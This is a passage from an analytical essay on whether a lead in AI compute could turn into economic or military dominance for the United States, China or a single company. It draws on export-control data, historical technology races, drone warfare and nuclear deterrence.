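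The lead could also lengthen if the leader cut off the follower's access to its models. Part of China's progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that roughly in half, to about 6.5 months.

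Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, but the lower end of its range is close to the Institute for Progress estimate. A two-year lead would let the leader use human-level AI workers before anyone else had them, but an economic lead would need a decade or more to become overwhelming if AI never exceeded human ability.

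Once both sides had reached the ceiling, the leader could still have more chips, more efficient software and better technology in the rest of its economy. Efficiency may be harder to copy than ability. By asking a model questions, a rival can learn a lot about what it can do, but little about how the leader gets so many answers out of each chip. But AI Futures Project describes algorithmic secrets as leaky and notes that leading companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Technology built into factories and machines would take longer to match, because the follower would have to build its own.

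### How two earlier leads ended

From the eighteenth century, Britain tried to keep its lead in textile machinery by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting many kinds of machine. Kokotajlo writes that spies and entrepreneurs evaded customs officials and took designs and expertise abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about two decades after Richard Arkwright opened the first successful mill of this kind. Britain let its skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and lifted the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843.

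But the United States did not overtake Britain in manufacturing until late in the nineteenth century, about a hundred years after Slater arrived. It had copied the machines within a generation, but needed people, railways, coal and capital to use them on the same scale. Britain's lead in industrial capacity therefore lasted several times longer than its lead in knowledge, and ended when a country with more people and resources built more factories.

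American companies lost their lead in semiconductors faster, partly because they sold the knowledge. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and its parent company was licensing it within five years. The licensees included the Japanese firm that became Sony. In 1970, Intel introduced the first commercially successful memory chip of the type that computers still use. After a government-backed research programme and heavy investment in factories, Japanese firms outsold American firms in these chips by the early 1980s and passed them in total chip sales in 1986.

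American firms regained first place in 1993. But by then some of them were designing chips and paying other companies to make them, and the most advanced manufacturing later moved to Taiwan. A lead in design can hide a dependence on someone else's factories, as it now does for the United States in AI chips.

Neither case involved AI workers, which could speed up both copying and building. But both cases suggest that a follower will probably get the leader's knowledge well before it can match the leader's production. If AI never exceeds human ability, the comparable question is how long a follower would take to match the leader's chips.

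### Which countries have the compute

Estimates of national compute differ because researchers count different things. AI Futures Project put the American share of advanced AI chips at 75 per cent in 2024, China's at 15 per cent and everyone else's at 10 per cent. Epoch AI found similar shares for the United States and China in May 2025 by adding up the performance of large groups of chips in known locations. This method can miss unreported sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

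Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates shares by who owns the chips, and gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. That share is falling and excludes smuggled chips. The 72 and 10 per cent cited earlier come from Epoch AI's most recent method, which uses customs records and Chinese production figures to estimate where chips end up.

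| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2024 | Advanced chips suitable for AI | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known groups of chips, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips by owner, without smuggled ones | Not comparable | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips by destination, including Chinese-made ones | 72% | About 10% |

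The American share of new chips appears to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's customs data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It adds that China received 18 per cent of the chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because its chips were less capable.

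On the customs figures, the United States has about seven times China's compute. The other 18 per cent is in third countries. The American lead would fall to about 2.6:1 if China could use all of that compute, and rise to 9:1 if the United States could. China is unlikely to gain access to all of it, but it already rents some.

A government can also narrow a rival's lead by concentrating its country's compute in one project. In the scenario behind AI Futures Project's estimate, China puts two-thirds of its compute into one national project, while American compute stays divided among competing companies. The Chinese project then has 10 per cent of the world's compute and the largest American project has 15 to 20 per cent, so a 5:1 lead between the countries shrinks to at most 2:1 between their largest projects.

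### Export controls and their leaks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the compute in the country.

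The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggling. Epoch AI combined evidence that chips were diverted on their way to China with evidence that they were resold there, such as interviews with traders, sale contracts and photographs. Trade statistics provide a separate check on one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

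Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. If Epoch AI's figure of 10 per cent excludes rented chips, including them raises China's share to 12.5 per cent and reduces the American lead from about 7:1 to a little under 6:1.

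On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk expects the rule to slow China's progress significantly if enforced, but doubts that the department will enforce it. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

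The size of the lead over the next few years also depends partly on American policy, and the government could choose to give some of it up. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

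If AI never exceeds human ability, export controls have a narrower effect. They can delay a follower's AI from reaching human level, but once it does, they only limit how many AI workers the follower can run. The controls would then have to last for as long as the leader wanted to keep its advantage in numbers.

### Whether China can make its own chips

China's production of AI chips is growing, but from a very low level. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

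Much of Huawei's recent output also depended on foreign parts. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Over that period, Nvidia's advantage in the supply of usable memory would fall from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give a gap of about a hundredfold.

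The gap might be smaller for running AI workers, because memory often limits how fast a chip can run a model. The 11-fold gap in memory may then matter more than the hundredfold gap in computing power. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, one of Huawei's newest chips moves as much data per second for each dollar as Nvidia's B300. If a cap led both sides to spend less on training and more on running AI workers, Huawei's chips would be relatively more useful, though still scarce.

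China would find it harder to make better processors. American controls restrict its access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions before 2030. Until then, Huawei's main manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC can, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

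The gap is also visible at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent as much as the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but it also reports that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, Horinger would have less than 3 per cent as much computing power as the largest data centre by early 2028.

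China has more room to expand its electricity supply, which even Anthropic describes as abundant and cheap. Cheap electricity partly makes up for inefficient chips. Horinger gets the equivalent of about 480 H100s from each megawatt that its computers use, while the figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) imply a world average of up to 1,500. China might therefore need about three times as much electricity for the same computing power, but it can probably supply that electricity more easily than the missing chips. In the United States, electricity could eventually limit computing power more than chips do.

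If AI never exceeds human ability, a rival may be able to make its own chips before a lead in computing power becomes decisive. AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. The group was mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and it agrees that China would be in a strong position if the crucial period came in the 2030s. With AI capped at human level, the remaining routes to dominance are mostly slower. In the runs of Sytsma's model without self-reinforcing technology, a lead typically took more than 14 years to become overwhelming, so one that began in 2027 would probably not get there until after 2040.

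### Dependence on Taiwan

The leader's own supply is also vulnerable. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade around Taiwan, which China claims, could cut off most of the new chips the United States relies on.

Such a crisis would not immediately make the two sides equal. The same report puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If the United States has 72 per cent of that and China has 10 per cent, they have about 12.3 million and 1.7 million. If the United States received no more chips and Huawei kept making the equivalent of 880,000 H100s a year, China would need about 12 years to catch up. China could catch up sooner if Huawei expanded or American chips wore out, or later if Huawei lost access to foreign parts.

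The disruption would also hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy. China therefore has a reason not to cause such a crisis for economic gain, but it might accept the damage if it expected the United States to become dominant.

### Why a lead has to be bought again

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold was sold in the past year, and only about 6 per cent was sold more than three years ago. If a leader stopped buying chips, its share of the world's compute would fall quickly. If China's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year while America's stayed the same, a 7:1 American lead would disappear in a little over two years.

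New chips are also much better at running AI workers. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, reports Epoch AI's estimate that one Nvidia GB300 chip can handle eight times as much long, independent AI work as an H200. The estimate is based on calculated capacities, and in a test with one model the GB300 achieved only about half of its predicted output. Epoch AI expects the next generation to improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2, so older chips may lose value relative to new ones more slowly in future.

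Chips would stay useful for longer if AI never exceeded human ability. When developers keep building larger models, old chips may become too slow or have too little memory to run them well. Under a cap, a chip that can run ten AI workers today can still run ten in five years, or more if software improves. The owner would replace it when it broke, or when a newer chip could do much more work with the same electricity and space. A leader that stopped buying chips would therefore lose its relative advantage but keep most of its workforce for some time.

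If both sides keep buying, the ratio of their computing power depends mainly on how much each can spend and which chips it is allowed to buy. Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that large American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's main companies. The Chinese companies' spending is growing slightly faster, at over 80 per cent a year in some estimates, against roughly 76 per cent for the American ones. Those rates are unlikely to last long, but if they did, the ratio of American to Chinese spending would take about 30 years to halve.

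A lasting slowdown in American investment would shrink the lead much sooner. If American spending stayed at $764 billion while Chinese spending grew by 50 per cent a year, China would catch up in about five years. American companies can justify spending that much only if their AI workers bring in enough revenue to cover it. If AI never exceeds human ability, their customers could eventually hire equally able AI workers from Chinese companies.

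## Whether an economic lead becomes military dominance

If the leader stays ahead despite copying and its rival's new chip factories, it could turn its extra AI workers into military power in three ways. A larger economy could pay for more forces, more researchers could develop better weapons, and more AI workers could analyse intelligence, plan operations and control unmanned vehicles. Capping AI at human ability does not prevent any of this. But an army also needs factories, tests and trained units, which AI workers cannot supply by themselves.

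### Buying more forces

If two states spend the same share of their output on their armed forces, the one that produces five times as much can buy five times as many aircraft, ships and missiles. In some kinds of battle, having five times as many weapons gives much more than a fivefold advantage. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester explained that the larger force fires more shots, while the smaller one has to divide its shots among more targets. In his "square law", a force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

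RAND researchers applied this law to aircraft in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), and ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts their example. One side has 300 advanced autonomous jets, which destroy nine opponents for every jet lost, and the other has 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so by this law the drones win and about 300 of them survive. The nine-to-one ratio comes from Germany's first jet fighter and the American propeller aircraft it faced in 1945, and the RAND team suspects that no side could do much better against a sophisticated opponent.

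The larger force may also be cheaper. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58. At those prices, 950 robotic fighters would cost about a third less than 300 J-20s.

Under the square law, a five-to-one lead in numbers makes up for a 25-fold disadvantage in quality. But the law assumes that every aircraft can find and fire at every enemy aircraft, and it leaves out terrain, supply and skill. More importantly, the leader's five-to-one advantage is in AI workers. To have five times as many aircraft, it would also need about five times the factories, engines and metals.

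### Cheap weapons and the side with factories

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If so, the state with the most data centres should also become the strongest military power, but the use of AI in recent wars gives some reason to doubt this.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use AI models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on computers with about a fourteenth of the computing power of an Nvidia H200. A million drones with such computers would have as much computing power as roughly 71,000 H200s, or about 4 per cent of the AI compute in China on the estimate used earlier. A shortage of large data centres would therefore not prevent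 a follower from building a drone force of that size, provided it could get the small chips.

Drones could instead use larger models in distant data centres, but only through communication links that an enemy can jam. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* predicts that militaries will combine onboard and remote models, because models small enough to run on a drone have narrower abilities. The leader's 15 million AI workers are therefore unlikely to be reliable pilots at the front. If software improved enough for a human-level AI to run on a drone, the drone would no longer need a data centre, and the compute lead might matter even less.

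Cheap weapons with modest AI could favour the state with more industry over the state with more compute. This matters especially for the United States and China, because China has far fewer AI chips than the United States but manufactures more goods and makes most of the world's small civilian drones. As drones become cheaper, armies find more uses for them and buy more. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* compares this to the demand for coal, which rose after engines became more efficient.

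Cheap weapons do not always help the side with more factories. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of adaptable, expendable drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. AI workers could design cheaper drones, update their software after each battle and find ways to make more of them in the same factory. A compute lead would then increase the military value of a state's existing industry.

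The advantage of existing factories is clearest in a war that starts soon and ends quickly. If the rivalry lasts for decades and robots can build new factories, the leader in computing power could use its AI workers to close an industrial gap, though its rival would also be building factories.

A military must also be able to use the drones it owns effectively. *The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026) argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces, and that drone swarms could restore the attacker's chances if commanders have a clear concept for using them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as a case study. More compute alone would not remove such obstacles.

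### Weapons research and the Gulf War

A leader with less industry might still win if its weapons were good enough. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the American-led coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War to show how much technology can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops, tanks and guns as the coalition or more, and plenty of time to prepare its defences. But the coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, which Aschenbrenner treats as a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

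In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of AI researchers, each smarter than any human scientist, could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

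The analogy still applies if AI never exceeds human ability, even though no AI researchers would be smarter than humans. As Aschenbrenner notes, the coalition's technology was not beyond comprehension. Human engineers had designed all of it, so AI workers of the same ability could design the next generation. The difficulty is that they might take a long time to get 20 years ahead of a rival that also has AI workers.

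Suppose the leader does research three times as fast as its rival and nothing leaks. It gains two years on the rival each year, so building a 20-year lead takes ten years. If researchers duplicate each other's work as much as in the earlier example, five times as many researchers would make progress only 2.2 times as fast, and the same lead would take about 16 years.

But AI workers would speed up the rival's research as well. The lead in the Gulf War was 20 to 30 years of progress at the pace of the late twentieth century. If the rival's research moved at four times that pace, and the leader's moved three times as fast as the rival's, the lead would grow each year by eight years of progress at the late-twentieth-century pace.

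| Leader's research speed compared with rival's | Time to gain a 20-year lead, rival at the old pace | Time to gain a 20-year lead, rival at four times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 16 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 5 times | 5 years | 1.25 years |

The case for a decisive research lead under a cap therefore depends on AI having sped up weapons research for both sides. It isn't known whether compute could produce the necessary difference in speed. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), treats it as uncertain whether a nation with ten times its adversary's AI compute could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. With the same penalty for duplicated work, ten times as many researchers would make progress 3.2 times as fast.

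Leaks would limit the lead, but much less once research had become very fast. If the leader worked at three times the old pace and its rival obtained every discovery five years later, the leader could never be more than 15 years ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. At 12 times the old pace, even a two-year delay would leave the rival 24 years behind.

Both sides also have to build the new weapons and train people to use them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's life. A leader's own fleet could become obsolete long before the leader could replace it.

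If turning a new design into a trained, equipped unit takes ten years, a lead in the laboratory takes ten years to reach the battlefield. AI workers could shorten this delay by simulating weapons and writing training programmes, but militaries would still need to flight-test a missile before relying on it. The rival could use the same years to copy the design or find a cheap countermeasure.

Technology may also have contributed less to the Gulf War victory than it appears. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in his 1996 article *Victory Misunderstood* that the coalition's losses were so low because its advanced weapons met poorly trained opponents who made serious mistakes. American marines with older tanks also suffered few losses. On his account, the same technology would have achieved much less against a skilled army, and a leader in AI would have to expect a major rival to have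 one. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that the war led some practitioners to mistake precision strikes for the only true revolution in military affairs, when military thinkers had seen them as the latest in a series.

Even this victory had limited political results. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled until the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in either war.

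### Staff work and analysis

A compute lead would probably help soonest in military headquarters, because much of the work there is reading, writing and planning. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI that combines intelligence reports, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, which can cut decision times from days to minutes. AI workers could do this from existing data centres, before any new factories are built.

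Extra AI workers become less useful once there are enough to process all the incoming intelligence. If 3 million can examine every satellite image and intercepted message on the day it arrives, another 12 million can only check the same material again. The RAND report predicts that armies will keep "mission command", in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to reach them. According to ScienceBlog, this is because front-line units know things that headquarters does not, and more analysis at headquarters can't supply the missing information.

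Planning could be an exception. Pruet and colleagues note that some attractive military moves turn out to be traps several decisions later. A side that plans far enough ahead can set traps its opponent doesn't see, so a small improvement in planning could suddenly become very valuable.

A compute lead might not provide much of this foresight, though. Suppose each decision has ten plausible options and a planner examines every combination. Looking one decision further ahead then takes ten times as much computation, so a five-to-one compute lead isn't enough for even one extra step. If good judgement narrows each choice to two options, the same lead gives about two extra steps. Those steps matter only if the traps lie within them.

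In cyber operations, a leader with more AI workers could search for more weaknesses in an enemy's software, but the follower's workers could find and repair the same weaknesses first. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which reprints RAND's main findings, predicts that AI will make military networks more resilient in the long term, although attackers will always be able to penetrate some of them. If so, a leader's advantage would be greatest before the follower had repaired its older software.

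The leading country's government would also have to gain control of the country's compute. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a country would need to redirect its computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A government with less compute but closer control over it could have more AI workers available in the first weeks of a war.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, believes that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared an organisation that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. A rival with a fifth as many AI workers as the leader could be better organised, particularly if it feared defeat. But this advantage might not last, since the leader could learn from the rival's methods.

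### How much economic size has mattered in war

How well economic size predicts the winners of past wars depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that a country's total output exaggerates its power if a large, poor population consumes most of that output. In the nineteenth century, Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars even though China's economy was larger. Beckley therefore multiplied total output by output per person. He found that this measure identified the winners of past wars and disputes more often than total output or the standard index of national capabilities.

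A state with AI workers would score very high on Beckley's measure. AI workers need electricity and chips but no food, housing or pensions, so a government could use much more of what they produce for war. If the United States produced twice as much as China with about a quarter of the people, it would have about eight times China's output per person and about 16 times its power by this measure. If AI workers do provide such a large surplus, comparing total output would underestimate the American advantage.

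But no such measure reliably predicts the outcome of a particular conflict. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel, 2019) found that the standard index of national capabilities predicted the outcomes of military disputes barely better than guessing. This partly supports Beckley, who also criticises that index. It is also a reason to be careful with his own measure, which leaves out geography, alliances and how much each side cares about the outcome.

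*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues from history that when technologically equal states fight for survival, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can settle the war. A shared cap would give both sides equally able AI, so a long war between them might follow this pattern and favour the more populous state. But in past wars, machines could not do most of what soldiers did. If robots eventually could, a state with fewer soldiers might make up the difference with more robots.

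Russia shows how little economic size can matter between nuclear powers. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's. On Beckley's measure, the American lead would be nearly 100 to one. Yet Winter-Levy points out that the United States has limited influence over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

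### Why nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence must meet two conditions to provide a decisive military advantage. It must cause an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match gradual improvements with their own AI projects. It must also undermine nuclear powers' ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

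A human-level cap makes the first condition harder to meet. Katzke and Futerman think that if AI transformed economies gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably stay close to the leader militarily. They accept that gradual gains could become decisive if nobody hindered or matched the leader, but consider this unlikely. Having five times as many AI workers would probably produce a gradual advantage, unless the extra researchers made a single very important discovery.

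The second condition applies whether or not AI exceeds human ability. Nuclear deterrence depends on a "second-strike capability", a state's ability to survive an attack and still respond with a devastating nuclear strike. In the interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy's colleague Nikita Lalwani described three ways an enemy might remove this capability: destroying all of the state's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, disabling the networks leaders use to order a launch, or intercepting the missiles after launch.

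Each would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker's chance of destroying all 100 is 37 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that escaped could make any victory meaningless.

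Winter-Levy and Lalwani give several reasons why AI may not make a nuclear first strike nearly certain to succeed. Submarines are quiet, the ocean is vast and noisy, and radar barely works under water. Launchers on land can move and hide, and the defender can add decoys or false signals that are much cheaper than the systems needed to see through them. A state also cannot rehearse a first strike on its real target, so its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an untested plan.

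A cap on AI ability strengthens most of these reasons. The follower would have equally able AI workers looking for better ways to hide its weapons. With 3 million of them, it could assign thousands to this task. It would also need only some of its weapons to survive. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report also argues that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems that no known method can always solve quickly. A good approximate answer may be enough, however, so this argument is weaker than the report's simpler point that no AI can analyse information it does not have.

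Other writers are less confident in deterrence. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would probably make it possible to find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage an enemy's forces and greatly improve missile defence. Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI might reveal the location of nuclear submarines and launchers, or help build a missile shield. These arguments mostly depend on inventions that superintelligent AI might make, so they are weaker if AI never exceeds human ability. They could still hold, because people already do research on better sensors and interceptors, and adding many AI researchers of equal ability might help them succeed sooner.

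Of these possibilities, missile defence depends the most on quantity. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which requires an industrial boom more than brilliant minds. If the rival launches 1,000 warheads and the leader fires five interceptors at each, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, there is about a 27 per cent chance that at least one warhead gets through. With ten interceptors per warhead, the chance falls to about one in 10,000.

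The calculation that production alone could defeat a nuclear arsenal assumes that interceptors fail independently. If one decoy or software error misleads all ten, the extra nine add nothing. The rival could also build more warheads and decoys or deliver its weapons by other means. Aschenbrenner's own example of successful defence is Iran's attack on Israel, in which he says defenders stopped about 99 per cent of 300 missiles. That defence would have been a failure if the three or so missiles that got through had carried nuclear warheads.

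Winter-Levy thinks the greatest danger comes if AI gives one side an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt, because their weapons may be vulnerable in the meantime. Rivals would notice a huge missile shield or thousands of new ocean sensors and could start to respond while the leader was still building, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing data it already collected. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its human analysts can process, so many AI workers of only human ability could make real progress here without any visible construction.

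Analyzing surveillance data to find nuclear weapons seems the most serious threat to deterrence that remains if AI never exceeds human ability. It could let the leading country find more mobile launchers than its rival expected. It would help much less against submarines, because the data on them is poor. Political leaders would also have to trust the analysis enough to risk their country's survival on it. Lalwani doubts that a president would take that risk, even if an AI system gave a location for every Chinese nuclear weapon.

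A military advantage too small for a successful first strike could still be dangerous. A rival that suspected its weapons were vulnerable might build more of them or prepare to launch at shorter notice, which would make an accidental war more likely. The leader would then be less safe, despite its improved forces.

### Superiority over non-nuclear states

A leader with more forces, a 20-year lead in weapons and enough trained units could probably defeat the army of a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, as the coalition defeated Iraq's. Hendrycks and colleagues use "subnuclear dominance" to mean the ability to subdue adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. They distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at one state's mercy. If AI never exceeded human ability, a compute lead could still plausibly bring subnuclear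 dominance, provided the leader also had the industry to use it. A strategic monopoly would require much more, because the leader would have to remove the nuclear threat from every hostile state.

Between nuclear powers, military strength would still affect the outcome of smaller disputes. Winter-Levy describes such contests as tests of nerve, which favor the side that cares more about the issue and will run the greater risk. A state with a large lead could therefore win influence in places that its rival did not consider worth a nuclear crisis, but it could not safely threaten the rival's territory or the survival of its government.

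The leader could also try to use its power over non-nuclear states to grow its economy. If it forced them to supply chips, minerals and factories, it might eventually produce more than half the world's output, the share that Davidson thought a country would need to outgrow everyone else. A nuclear rival could resist by promising to defend those states, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their allies during the Cold War. But a promise to risk nuclear war for another country is less believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack at home, so some of those states might build their own nuclear weapons.

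## Whether a single company could gain such an advantage

A company that ran most of the world's AI workers would face the same obstacles as a state and would have no army or nuclear weapons. It would own far less physical capital than a country, and its government could tax it, break it up or take it over. But a company is easier to coordinate. A government would have to stop its own firms from making profitable sales that spread technology abroad, while a company can just refuse to make them. For this reason, Davidson asks in his Forethought essay whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

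### Davidson's company case

The company would first gain a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time. It might be the first to automate its own research, and then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. Davidson expects AI workers eventually to do far more cognitive work than people, so a company with the only good AI workers would control nearly all the world's cognitive work.

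The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, because cognitive work produces little without machines and buildings. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times yearly world output. No company could buy that much, so it would need machines that build more machines. It would also have to overtake everyone else before a rival developed equally good AI. Suppose it buys $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹, or $512 trillion.

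Davidson would bet against such fast growth soon after AI reaches human level. He expects physical capital to double about once a year at that stage, and at that rate the same growth would take about nine years. Even if the rest of the world grew at only 3 per cent a year, its $400 trillion would become about $520 trillion in that time, which would leave the company slightly behind.

The $400 trillion target may be too high, since much of the world's capital is houses, roads and offices that do little to help build robots. In the discussion under the essay, Davidson agreed to count capital by its usefulness to the new economy. If only a tenth of the world's capital counted, the company would need a little over five doublings, or more than five years at his estimated rate.

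### What his later edit changes

Davidson later edited the essay to say that the calculation should use the AI available just after a software-driven intelligence explosion. He explained in the comments that when the explosion ends, rivals catch up to equally good AI. If they still own more machines at that point, they also learn more by building them, so their machines improve faster and the company can never overtake them. But until then, the company has much better AI than anyone else and more time to experiment with robots.

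This made the company's success seem more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it. His most plausible version has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps shrinking. The doubling time has to shrink because at a constant one month, $250 billion grows to only $16 trillion in six months.

If AI never exceeds human ability, Davidson's original estimate of one year per doubling is more relevant than the edited one. Software research could still make AI workers cheaper, but engineers no better than the best people would have to design the robots. The company's monopoly would also end as soon as a second company reached human level. If that took seven months, the average time by which Chinese models have trailed American ones, $1 trillion of capital would grow to about $1.5 trillion, less than half a per cent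 of the world's stock. To pass the world's $400 trillion in that time, the machines would have to double about every 25 days.

### Buying up compute instead

Once several companies have equally able AI, one of them could control most of the world's cognitive work only if it controlled most of the compute, and no company is close to doing that.

Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total. The table combines ownership figures from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) with Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of how much the leading AI developers use. All figures in the table are in H100 equivalents and are for about the end of 2025.

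| Company | Compute it owns | Compute its AI developers use |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 1.6 million |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | No estimate |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | No estimate |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
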